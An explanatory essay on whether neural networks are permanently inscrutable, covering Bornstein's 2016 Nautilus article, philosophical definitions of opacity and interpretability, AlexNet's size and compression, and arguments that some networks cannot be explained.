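# Are neural networks permanently inscrutable? Bornstein's 2016 question and the opacity of deep learning

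## What did Bornstein ask in 2016, and what did he conclude?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They label photographs, translate between languages and run today's chatbots. The engineers who build them can inspect every number inside a network but may still be unable to explain how it produced a given answer. This is usually called opacity. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, even with full access to it. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model (here, a trained neural network) produces its outputs, and it is also the name of the research field that studies this.

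In 2016 Aaron M. Bornstein, a researcher at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, asked whether neural networks would always be opaque. His essay, *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, appeared in issue 40 of the science magazine Nautilus, and its web page is dated 29 August. Bornstein studies how people use memories to make sense of the present and plan ahead, and he draws comparisons to neuroscience throughout the essay.

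### Inside a network

The basic part of a network is the neuron, a unit that turns many input numbers into one output number. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it counts. In LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, a chapter of his textbook, Michael Nielsen gives the example of a neuron that models someone's decision whether to go to a cheese festival. Its three inputs are whether the weather is good, whether a partner wants to come, and whether the festival is near public transport, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their weights are 6, 2 and 2 respectively. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. If the sum exceeds a cut-off of 5, the output is 1 (go), and otherwise it is 0.

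Suppose the sun is out, the partner is unwilling and there is no public transport nearby. The sum is 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 6, which is above 5, so the output is 1. On a rainy day with a willing partner and a station next door, the sum is 6 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the output is 0. With these numbers, the weather alone determines the output. With a cut-off of 3, the same rainy day gives an output of 1, but a rainy day with a willing partner and no station still gives 0, because the sum is only 2. Changing one number gives the neuron a different policy, and a reader can state either policy in a sentence.

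That is easy only because Nielsen picked the weights himself and named every input. Neither is true of most neurons in a working network. Each layer of neurons takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so a neuron in the fifth layer combines numbers that four other layers have already combined. A network with many layers is called "deep", and the value a neuron takes while the network processes a particular input is its activation. An algorithm sets the weights through training. It runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process.

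Bornstein's example of a deep network was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012 to recognise what a photograph shows. It has 650,000 neurons in eight layers and 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their original paper. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training, and nearly all of them are weights. The input is 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each point of a 224-by-224 image, and the output is a probability for each of 1,000 categories. AlexNet's inner neurons differ slightly from the festival neuron because each outputs the sum itself if it is positive and 0 if it is not. AlexNet has so many weights because its neurons have so many connections. Two neighbouring layers have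 4,096 neurons each, and every neuron in one feeds every neuron in the next, so connecting just these two layers takes 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million.

Training AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two graphics processors. A variant of the network then won the field's 2012 contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that at about this time a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of these methods, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. After AlexNet, researchers in practice disregarded that objection, although the network's results had not answered it.

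Publishing a network's source code doesn't answer the question either. The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's source code in March 2025 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*), so anyone can now read it. But such code specifies how to train and run a network, while whatever AlexNet learned about telling a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian is in its weights.

The neural networks that most people now encounter are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. These models are much larger than AlexNet. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and 2.7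 trillion according to Fortune (2026). Reading one parameter a second without a break would take under two years for AlexNet and more than 85,000 years for Kimi K3.

### The case for pessimism

Bornstein's Nautilus article opens with Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM who had built a neural network for a large insurance corporation. He could not explain it to the client, whose staff had no training in machine learning, though Bornstein adds that such training might not have helped. Malioutov therefore also offered a second model, made of rules he could state in simple terms. The client chose the second model even though it was less accurate and the company was mathematically sophisticated and cared about every percentage point. Bornstein then uses a study of pneumonia patients to show that there can be reasons other than comfort for such a choice. In that study, readable rules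 exposed a dangerous pattern that the more accurate networks had very probably learned too.

Bornstein's central claim is that because a network is a computer program, people can know everything about *what* it does, down to the last multiplication, and yet discern very little about *how* or *why* it does it. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist then affiliated with Cornell University, told Bornstein that to understand AlexNet one would need some understanding of its 60 million numbers. This is a demanding standard. If understanding a network means understanding each of those numbers, AlexNet's size is enough to make it inscrutable, but size alone is little obstacle if a coarser description will do.

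Requiring a model to be interpretable adds a constraint beyond fitting the data, so the model may lose accuracy. Earlier that year, David Gunning, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had shown a chart with deep networks at the accurate, least understandable end and decision trees, which are branching sets of readable rules, at the other. Bornstein describes the outcome as a choice between an oracle that tells you with high accuracy what will happen and one that tells you why but is less accurate. He supports the trade-off with only the chart and two anecdotes, the insurer's and the hospital's, which is thin evidence for a claim so central to his argument. Many sceptics still rely on it. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, the belief that nobody can achieve interpretability in any meaningful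 sense usually stems from a supposed conflict between quality and interpretability.

A researcher could keep the accurate network and explain it afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in the essay that such post-hoc explanations (produced after training by a separate method) may reflect what the observer would like to be true. Yosinski's own pictures of what excites a neuron gave her some support. Neuroscience has had the same worry for years. Bornstein cites the cognitive neuroscientist Martha Farah, who reported in a 2014 review the fear that brain images are more the researchers' inventions than their observations. He tentatively concludes from this parallel that the obstacle may lie in the study of intelligence itself rather than in any particular kind of brain. Two cases are little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the parallel might equally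 arise because both groups use similar methods, probing single parts and observing what becomes active.

Even an accurate explanation may disappoint. Dhruv Batra of Virginia Tech told Bornstein that machines pick up facts about their dataset rather than facts about the world. His example was a network whose answers about window drapes depended on finding a bed. Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuit, which stopped working when the room temperature changed, is a hardware example of the same problem. A correct explanation of such a system describes a coincidence in its training, so it gives little help in predicting what the system will do elsewhere, though people at least know to expect trouble. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, saw this brittleness as the main reason to want interpretable models.

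The last difficulty is defining "interpretability". Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, had pointed out that scholars disagree about what it is, and Bornstein wonders whether it is one of what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, single names for many different things. The essay's best evidence comes from a workshop on human interpretability that summer, which Malioutov had helped to organise. Each member of a panel there defined the term differently. The group then seemed to agree that an interpretable model has to be simple, but disagreed about what simplicity means. The workshop ended without settling whether the simplest model is the one that uses the fewest features of the data, the one that draws the sharpest distinctions, or the shortest program.

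### Networks as animals

Bornstein contrasts this with researchers who had stopped waiting for a definition or a theory and started doing experiments. One of them, Yosinski, said he was trying to understand deep networks the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans. These researchers probe individual components, catalogue how the insides of a network respond to small changes in the input, and remove pieces to see how the rest compensates. Removing pieces is called ablation, and neuroscientists have long learned from brain injuries in much the same way.

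In Yosinski's demonstration, as Nautilus describes it, a webcam fed video of him into a trained network while software displayed the activity of its neurons in real time, and he picked out one that responded to his face. Human brains have cells like that too, many of them in a region called the fusiform face area. Neuroscientists needed positron emission tomography and a series of studies, beginning in 1992, to identify that region, whereas Yosinski could read his artificial neuron directly from the running program. This difference favours the optimists, because it means that poor access to the neurons is not part of what makes networks hard to understand.

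Batra studied networks from the outside. His group, in a project led by the graduate students Abhishek Das and Harsh Agrawal, used a network that takes in only a small patch of a picture at a time, and recorded which patches it took in before it answered a question. Bornstein likens the method to eye tracking. The group made the finding about the bed this way. That finding counts against networks as learners, but it also counts in favour of the method, because it showed how a network reached its answers.

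### What the essay concludes

Nobody quoted in Bornstein's essay quite insists that interpretation is impossible, despite the subtitle's claim that "some insist interpretation is impossible". Rudin doubts explanations made after the fact and builds models that people can read. Lipton questions whether interpretability is always worth pursuing, and suggests that researchers working with enormous datasets might instead trust empirical success. The word "impossible" appears in the text in a narrower claim, that some people believe it might be impossible to define transparency in the way a proposed European "right to explanation" would need. Bornstein never claims that opacity is permanent, unlike Yampolskiy (2019), who argues for impossibility in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*.

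Bornstein's conclusion is about the form that understanding will take. Many of the researchers he interviewed were optimistic that theorists would one day find a single set of laws, comparable to Newton's *Principia*, governing how machines and perhaps people learn. Others saw little reason to expect it. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, warned that "understanding" may be what Wittgenstein called a cluster concept, one with many partly distinct definitions. He suggested that if an understanding of networks comes, it may resemble Darwin's *Origin of Species* more than the *Principia*.

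The two books stand for different hopes. Newton gave a few laws from which a reader can calculate the path of a planet nobody has yet observed. Darwin gave one general mechanism, natural selection, and many cases, but deducing the beak of a particular finch also requires knowing its island, food and ancestors. A *Principia* for neural networks would let an engineer predict what a network will learn from its design and training data. An *Origin* would explain in general why networks come to have the parts they have, but she would still need to examine each new network.

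Bornstein tentatively sides with Pigliucci. Interpretability "may emerge piecemeal", he writes in Nautilus, as a taxonomy of typical specimens, with explanations that hold only in their context. Experiments and post-hoc accounts could turn out to be "the only kind of light we can expect", rather than a way of groping in the dark until a theory arrives. The answer to the title's question is therefore closer to no than to yes, but it is a modest no. Biologists do not regard living things as inscrutable, but they cannot list everything a cell does, and explaining some parts well does not guarantee anything about the parts nobody has examined.

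### Early replies

Bloggers discussed the essay within weeks. In September 2016, Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, agreed that "brute complexity" might put the decisions of such networks beyond our understanding even if we had all the details. It proposed adding a module that tracks the whole system and reports the broad currents of activity within it, which the blogger thought began to sound like consciousness. But the module's reports would also be explanations from outside the process, so Rudin's objection would apply to them. R. Scott Bakker's *On the Interpretation of Artificial Souls* replied the same month and linked the "Inscrutability Problem" to the old philosophical puzzle of how a thought can be about anything.

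A more useful disagreement came in February 2017 from the blog Bayesian Investor, which was answering other writers and does not mention Bornstein. The blogger accepted that neural networks are opaque but objected to the term "black box", and especially to the idea that nobody could find out a network's reasons "even in principle". The blogger argued that networks are hard to understand mostly because the information they encode is complex and their designers rarely tried to make it readable, and that the tax code is hard to understand for similar reasons. On this view, one can always write out how a network reached a choice as a long sum of weighted inputs, whether it has 20 terms or 1,000.

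AlexNet has 150,528 inputs, so its sum would be much longer, and few people would accept it as an explanation. Bayesian Investor's account of why is that people want an explanation to be in ordinary language, lose no information, contain no arbitrary-looking numbers and fit in working memory, but seldom ask whether this is feasible. Bayesian Investor thought some of these requirements might be as hard to meet as building human-level AI. They also conflict. If all 60 million weights matter to what AlexNet does, no explanation can keep all the information in them and still fit in working memory. Anyone who insists on both will always find networks inscrutable, whatever researchers discover about them. If an explanation can leave some information out, it remains an open question whether networks are permanently inscrutable.

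### Understood by whom, and for what?

Bornstein's title combines several questions, and people who appear to disagree about it are often answering different ones. One question is whether anyone, with any amount of time and any instruments, could work out how a trained network does what it does. The answer depends on the networks and on what counts as having worked it out. The remark about the 60 million numbers, the face neuron and the hope of a *Principia* all bear on this question. An expert's failure today shows that the task is hard. Showing that it is permanently beyond people would take a different kind of argument, which the essay does not give.

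Malioutov's trouble with his client, an insurance company, arose partly because its staff did not know machine learning. They would have been just as lost with a network that specialists understood completely. Whether a model is opaque always depends on who is trying to understand it. Even if researchers one day explained every circuit in a hospital's model, the patient and most of the doctors would still have to trust the researchers' explanation.

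The client trusted the model it could follow over a more accurate one, which suggests that the model that wins a buyer's trust may not be the one that deserves it. Lipton suggested that a good enough record of success might substitute for understanding. Batra replied, in effect, that a record covers only the conditions under which it was compiled, and that a person who does not know how a system works does not know how it will fail. They could still disagree even if we learned whether networks can be understood, because the dispute is about how much a person needs to know before relying on one.

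## What would count as understanding a network?

People call a network inscrutable for several reasons, and some are easy to remove. Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the training to follow a system even when they can see it. And some opacity comes from machine learning itself, at the scale it requires.

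A company can keep its model secret for as long as it likes, but it can also end the secrecy by publishing the model. Teaching can fix a lack of technical training, which was the first obstacle for Malioutov's insurance client. Neither publication nor teaching helps a specialist who already has access to every weight. Burrell attributed the remaining opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Of these three sources of opacity, only the mismatch could make networks permanently inscrutable.

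### Opaque to whom?

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a sense in which a process could be permanently opaque to a person. Philosophers now apply his definition to neural networks. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all of them.

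The clause about the nature of X makes opacity relative to the knower. People live for decades and can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a creature that lived for a million years and had a far larger memory might find nothing opaque in AlexNet. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes opacity as a property of an AI system from opacity as a situation that human knowers are in, which is the kind Humphreys's definition describes.

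The words "all" and "relevant" matter just as much. Humphreys notes that one person may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. AlexNet is essentially opaque to us if every weight is a relevant element, as Yosinski's remark implied, but perhaps not if a coarser description is enough. The definition leaves this open, since Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process.

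Knowing every step of a network's computation might not be enough to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. Patterns would be just as hard to recognise in a printout of a network's multiplications. In an earlier book Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. The philosopher Kathleen Creel objected in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that the examination could take longer than a human lifetime, and that someone who finished it might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

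Humphreys also allowed that opacity can disappear without anybody following the steps. Scientists run many simulations because they cannot solve the equations exactly. If mathematicians found an exact solution, he wrote, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. The old computation would still be hard to follow, but nobody would need it. Similarly, even if a network's steps are essentially opaque, someone could still find a shorter account of what it computes.

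Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, reads the definition more practically, so that a process is opaque if the person who has to decide can't survey the steps from input to useful output in time. On this reading, opacity depends largely on the time and resources needed for checking, though the blog concedes that some of it may be more fundamental. A later post, *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), applies the idea to language models and argues that a running copy of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also has no insight into its own machinery.

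### Following the arithmetic

Zachary Lipton, whose doubts about interpretability Bornstein had reported, set out three more concrete tests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). A model has *simulatability* if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A learning procedure has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it will always arrive at a single solution.

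Suppose a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, estimates the monthly rent of a flat. The estimate is 12 times the floor area in square metres, plus 100 times the number of bedrooms, minus 30 times the distance from the centre in kilometres. For a two-bedroom flat of 50 square metres, 4 kilometres out, that gives 600 + 200 − 120 = 680. A person who takes ten seconds for each of the three multiplications and two additions finishes in under a minute and can see that floor area contributed most.

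A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications and 9,999 additions. At ten seconds per step, a person would need more than 55 hours to work through them and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end. A small neural network with three inputs, two inner neurons and one output needs only eight multiplications, five additions and two checks on whether a sum is positive, which would take two and a half minutes at the same pace. The network is far easier to follow than the large linear model, even though linear models are usually considered more readable than networks.

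Lipton concludes that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. He admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. AlexNet fails by any sensible limit, since reading its weights at one a second would take nearly two years. If understanding means simulatability, then large networks are permanently inscrutable, and so are large linear models.

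Decomposability gives different results. The linear model with 10,000 inputs passes if every input has a plain meaning, but the small network fails if nobody can say what its two inner neurons stand for. Lipton warns against relying too much on this test, because a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight connecting vaccination with the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, the weight may be positive because people at higher risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated.

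Linear models pass the test of algorithmic transparency because training them provably converges to a unique solution, but mathematicians have no such guarantee for deep networks on new problems. Lipton adds that humans fail all three tests.

Following one decision is also much easier than following a whole model. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints (2^20). A doctor could trace one patient's path in a minute or two, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Creel objects to treating knowledge of one path as knowledge of the whole model, because the path someone manages to trace may just be the simplest, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

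### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in one run on a particular machine with particular data.

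A person can have one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, did the same calculation with two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that their field had not noticed, so they had known the algorithm without fully knowing how the code carried it out. Run transparency matters for telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data in ways that reading the code would not reveal.

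Given a neural network's weights and an image, a person could trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel argues that what is missing is functional transparency. She distinguishes two algorithms in machine learning, the one that guides the training and the one that the network learns. Textbooks describe the training algorithm in full, but nobody wrote the learned one. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it from the network's parts.

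Of these definitions, functional transparency comes closest to the "how" and "why" that Bornstein found missing. It requires knowing only the rules that the 60 million numbers jointly implement, not the numbers themselves, if there are rules a person could grasp.

### Which property makes a network opaque?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen looked for what makes networks opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms.

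Writers have blamed five properties of networks:

- size, meaning the number of parameters;
- continuity, because networks compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols;
- nonlinearity, because the output need not change in proportion to the input;
- instrumentality, which is Søgaard's word for parameters with no defined meaning;
- incrementality, because networks learn from small batches of examples in a particular order.

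Søgaard takes a model that people can already follow, such as a small decision tree, adds one property and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

Nonlinearity does not make a network inscrutable. One of Søgaard's examples starts with a number x and computes f, which is 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise x. It then computes g, which is 4f + 3 if f is above 15 and otherwise x. A reader can work out that g equals x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond that. An input of 10 gives 10, an input of 20 gives 83 and an input of 40 gives 499. The function has two jumps but is still easy to describe. Continuity does not make a network inscrutable either, since anyone can follow a rule that depends on height and age. On instrumentality, Søgaard observes that mass is the product of volume and density, and that people routinely treat such combinations as one quantity.

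Size makes a model opaque. No reader could keep track of a decision tree with a million nested questions. Even a model that only weighs words against each other becomes opaque as it grows. Listing the eight positive words that outweighed four negative ones fairly explains its classification of a short film review, but this kind of explanation fails when thousands of words matter and no short list of them is decisive.

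Size does not make a model training-opaque, however. A Naive Bayes classifier has a separate probability for each word, but anyone can calculate any of them from the training data. The order of training causes this second problem. A network with just two parameters is training-opaque if their values depend on the order in which it processed thousands of examples and nobody recorded that order. Søgaard argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent. Networks usually start with random weights, so by an extremely unlikely coincidence one could start out identical to a network that had already been trained. The two would be equally hard to read, even though only one had been trained.

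Søgaard tested no readers, so these verdicts rest on his own sense of what is easy to follow. He proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, but says he cannot prove that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. His comparison with mass is the weakest step in the argument, because physicists gave mass a name and a place in a theory, and an inner neuron may have neither. A person could do all the arithmetic of the two-neuron network above without knowing what its neurons represent. Whether that person understands the network depends on whether understanding requires simulatability or decomposability, and Søgaard's argument works best for simulatability.

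If size is the problem, people need a smaller stand-in for the network. Søgaard treats the search for one as a minimisation:

total cost = disagreement with the original network + λ × number of parameters in the stand-in

The number λ (lambda) sets how much fidelity to give up for brevity. He compares this with summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Researchers can remove 19 of every 20 parameters from some networks with only a small drop in performance, but doing that to AlexNet would still leave 3 million. Some networks may have no stand-in that is both short and faithful, and Søgaard's argument does not settle whether such networks exist.

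Søgaard also argues that networks are less opaque than people. A doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows may diagnose the next bushy-browed patient partly for that reason, without being aware of it, and nobody can inspect her reasoning. Anyone with access to a network, however, can print out every calculation it makes. This shows only that researchers have better access to networks than to people's reasoning. That access is a real advantage, but it helps only if someone can make sense of the printout.

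### One word for several things

These tests give conflicting results for the same models, as Bornstein's essay in Nautilus would lead one to expect. Minsky called words such as "consciousness" and "emotion" "suitcase words", and he thought that treating such a word as the name of one thing limits what people can find out. On this view, Lipton's and Creel's lists are attempts to unpack "interpretability". Pigliucci's comparison with Wittgenstein allows for a word that can't be unpacked so neatly. Wittgenstein's best-known example was "game". Chess, football and patience resemble each other in various ways, but he saw no single feature that all games share. If "understanding" is like that, people can recognise clear cases without there being any definition to discover.

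The panel at the 2016 workshop tried to explain interpretability through simplicity, but the definitions of simplicity it considered can rank the same two models in opposite orders. For example, one model might be a table that gives a separate risk of complications from pneumonia for every age from 0 to 100, and the other a rule that flags anyone who is over 65 or has asthma. The table is simpler by number of features, because it uses only age, while the rule is simpler by length of program. Neither ranking is a mistake, so more discussion would not have shown the panel which one was right. People can still ask whether networks are permanently inscrutable, provided they say which kind of understanding they mean.

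### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists who use a network often care about it only as a means of understanding something else, such as skin cancer or earthquakes. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, which she calls link uncertainty, limits this understanding more than the model's opacity does.

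She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which anyone can follow every step. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, although the rule requires only 30% of neighbours to match. But the model by itself showed only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Examining it more closely would not have shown whether they do. That took studies of how people actually choose where to live, which came many years later.

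Sullivan then compares three networks she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles, and doctors already have ample evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. Another, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 medical problems from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Shown five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation, but the network was also using grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do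 with hormones.

People can learn more about the world from some of the three networks than from others, so if Sullivan is right that all three are equally opaque, opacity cannot explain the difference. Opacity can still be a problem, because the objection to the dating-site study depends on knowing that the network used grooming, which is a fact about how the network works. Sullivan partly agrees. She thinks that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, and that maps of the image regions that most affect an output help a lot to show whether a model is suitable.

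In some research, the network's reasons don't matter. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They identified the three measurements that mattered most to its accuracy, guessed a formula, constructed counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the result. The proof does not depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

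In Duede's other case, a network predicted where aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. The revised theory then needed its own evidence.

Duede limits his claim to networks that suggest ideas people can check by other means. When a network makes a diagnosis, its output is itself the conclusion and no proof follows, so he thinks people will usually need the reasons for it. Lipton had suggested that a good record might be enough, but Duede holds that success on test data typically falls short of the justification most disciplines require. A patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis is also asking for something different from what an engineer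 wants to know about the whole network. The table shows how completely each of three people can usually understand a large network.

| Who | The weights | The procedure | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Can read every number, but cannot take them all in | Knows how the training works, and knows only parts of what the network learned | Can trace every calculation, but may not find a reason that a person could state |
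| User, such as a doctor | Can read them only if the builder shares them | Depends on the builder's account | Can compare it with her own knowledge of the case |
| Person affected, such as a patient | Can read them only if the builder publishes them, and would seldom gain from it | Depends on what the builder or user chooses to explain | Knows the outcome and any reasons that the user passes on |

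## Is there a proof that some networks are beyond human understanding?

Søgaard's comparison with plot summaries left open whether some networks have no stand-in that is both short and faithful. A proof that a network in real use has none would be the pessimists' best argument. Several published theorems sound like such a proof, but they don't establish a limit on what people can understand without further assumptions. They concern perfect copies of a network's behaviour, or questions that probably no computer can answer quickly for every conceivable network.

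The strongest case for permanent opacity is that a network that performs well must have absorbed much of the world's detail, so it has no short description. By this reasoning, any description people can understand will be wrong about the network somewhere, because people can understand only short descriptions. Even if a good description existed, finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

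### A short recipe and a long result

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the best statement of the first step. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students in deep learning courses come to understand them. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

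Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think any list for Go would have a long tail, so a player who learned a few rules would still miss much of what matters. They expect the same of object recognition, because many facts about the world do not follow from other facts. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and the one in a famous song is red. A network that knew as much about balloons as a person does would have to store all of this.

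AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so the weights fill as much space as 400 books, which would take almost eight years to read at one a week.

Much of that space is unnecessary. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) shrank AlexNet in three steps. First, they deleted the connections with the smallest weights and retrained the rest, which left 6.7 million of the 61 million weights they counted. Then they sorted each layer's remaining weights into groups and gave every weight in a group the same value, so the file needed only a list of the shared values and a short code for each connection. In their small example, 16 weights of 32 bits each take 512 bits. With four shared values, the list takes 4 × 32 bits and the codes take 16 × 2 bits, 160 in total. Finally, they gave the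 most common codes the fewest bits. AlexNet shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.78% of the test images both before and after.

AlexNet therefore fits in the space of about 12 books, and its count of 60 million parameters greatly overstates how much it had learned. The shortest description may be smaller than 6.9 megabytes, since a successful compression sets only an upper limit. Lillicrap and Kording, who cite this work, thought that networks trained on AlexNet's photographs could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 free parameters, though they mention a possible exception. At 4 bytes each, 100,000 parameters would fill a 200-page book.

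It would be a book of numbers, however. Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't understand any of these compressed networks in any meaningful sense, and the codes in Han and colleagues' file are harder to read than the original weights. The smaller AlexNet also gives at least a few different answers from the original, since the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 19.70% of images, compared with 19.73% before compression.

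Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains performing complex tasks can be summarized the way physicists summarize a gas, by its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to the animal's birth. They argue that a short description of a network can't do the network's task if that task depends on a world too complicated to describe briefly.

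That is a demanding requirement for a description. A person can understand how a dictionary is organised without learning its entries, and could similarly understand how a network stores and uses facts about balloons without being able to list them. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model of eye movements might be useful for predicting them. They also say that it may one day be possible to understand a trained network, and that if it is impossible, researchers may want to look for a proof.

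### Does an explanation have to be exact?

Yampolskiy claims to have proved that some decisions of very advanced systems are unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. In his main example, a network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that includes all hundred, with their weights, is just a copy of the model. He argues that citing only the top one or two is inaccurate because the rest also contributed.

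He supports this with an argument about file compression. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings (four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string), so no method can shorten all eight and still recover each one. The same holds for strings of any length. This proves that some strings cannot be shortened, but a particular network's weights may not be among them. Most long strings are noise, whereas Han and colleagues found AlexNet's weights to be highly redundant.

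The mortgage example also doesn't prove Yampolskiy's claim, because an explanation can leave out most of the inputs and still be exactly right. On a sunny day, "the weather was good" guarantees the output of Nielsen's cheese festival neuron, regardless of the inputs for the partner and the trains. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls this a sufficient reason. It gives the example of a machine that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. If a mortgage network refuses everyone who has defaulted twice, those defaults fully explain a refusal, even though the network also gave weight to 98 other facts. Some decisions may depend on small contributions from all hundred facts and have no short sufficient reason, but Yampolskiy would have to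 show that the important decisions are of this kind.

Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a more general theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. Rao shows that an explanation with significantly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, yet be shorter than the model's own shortest program, which is a contradiction.

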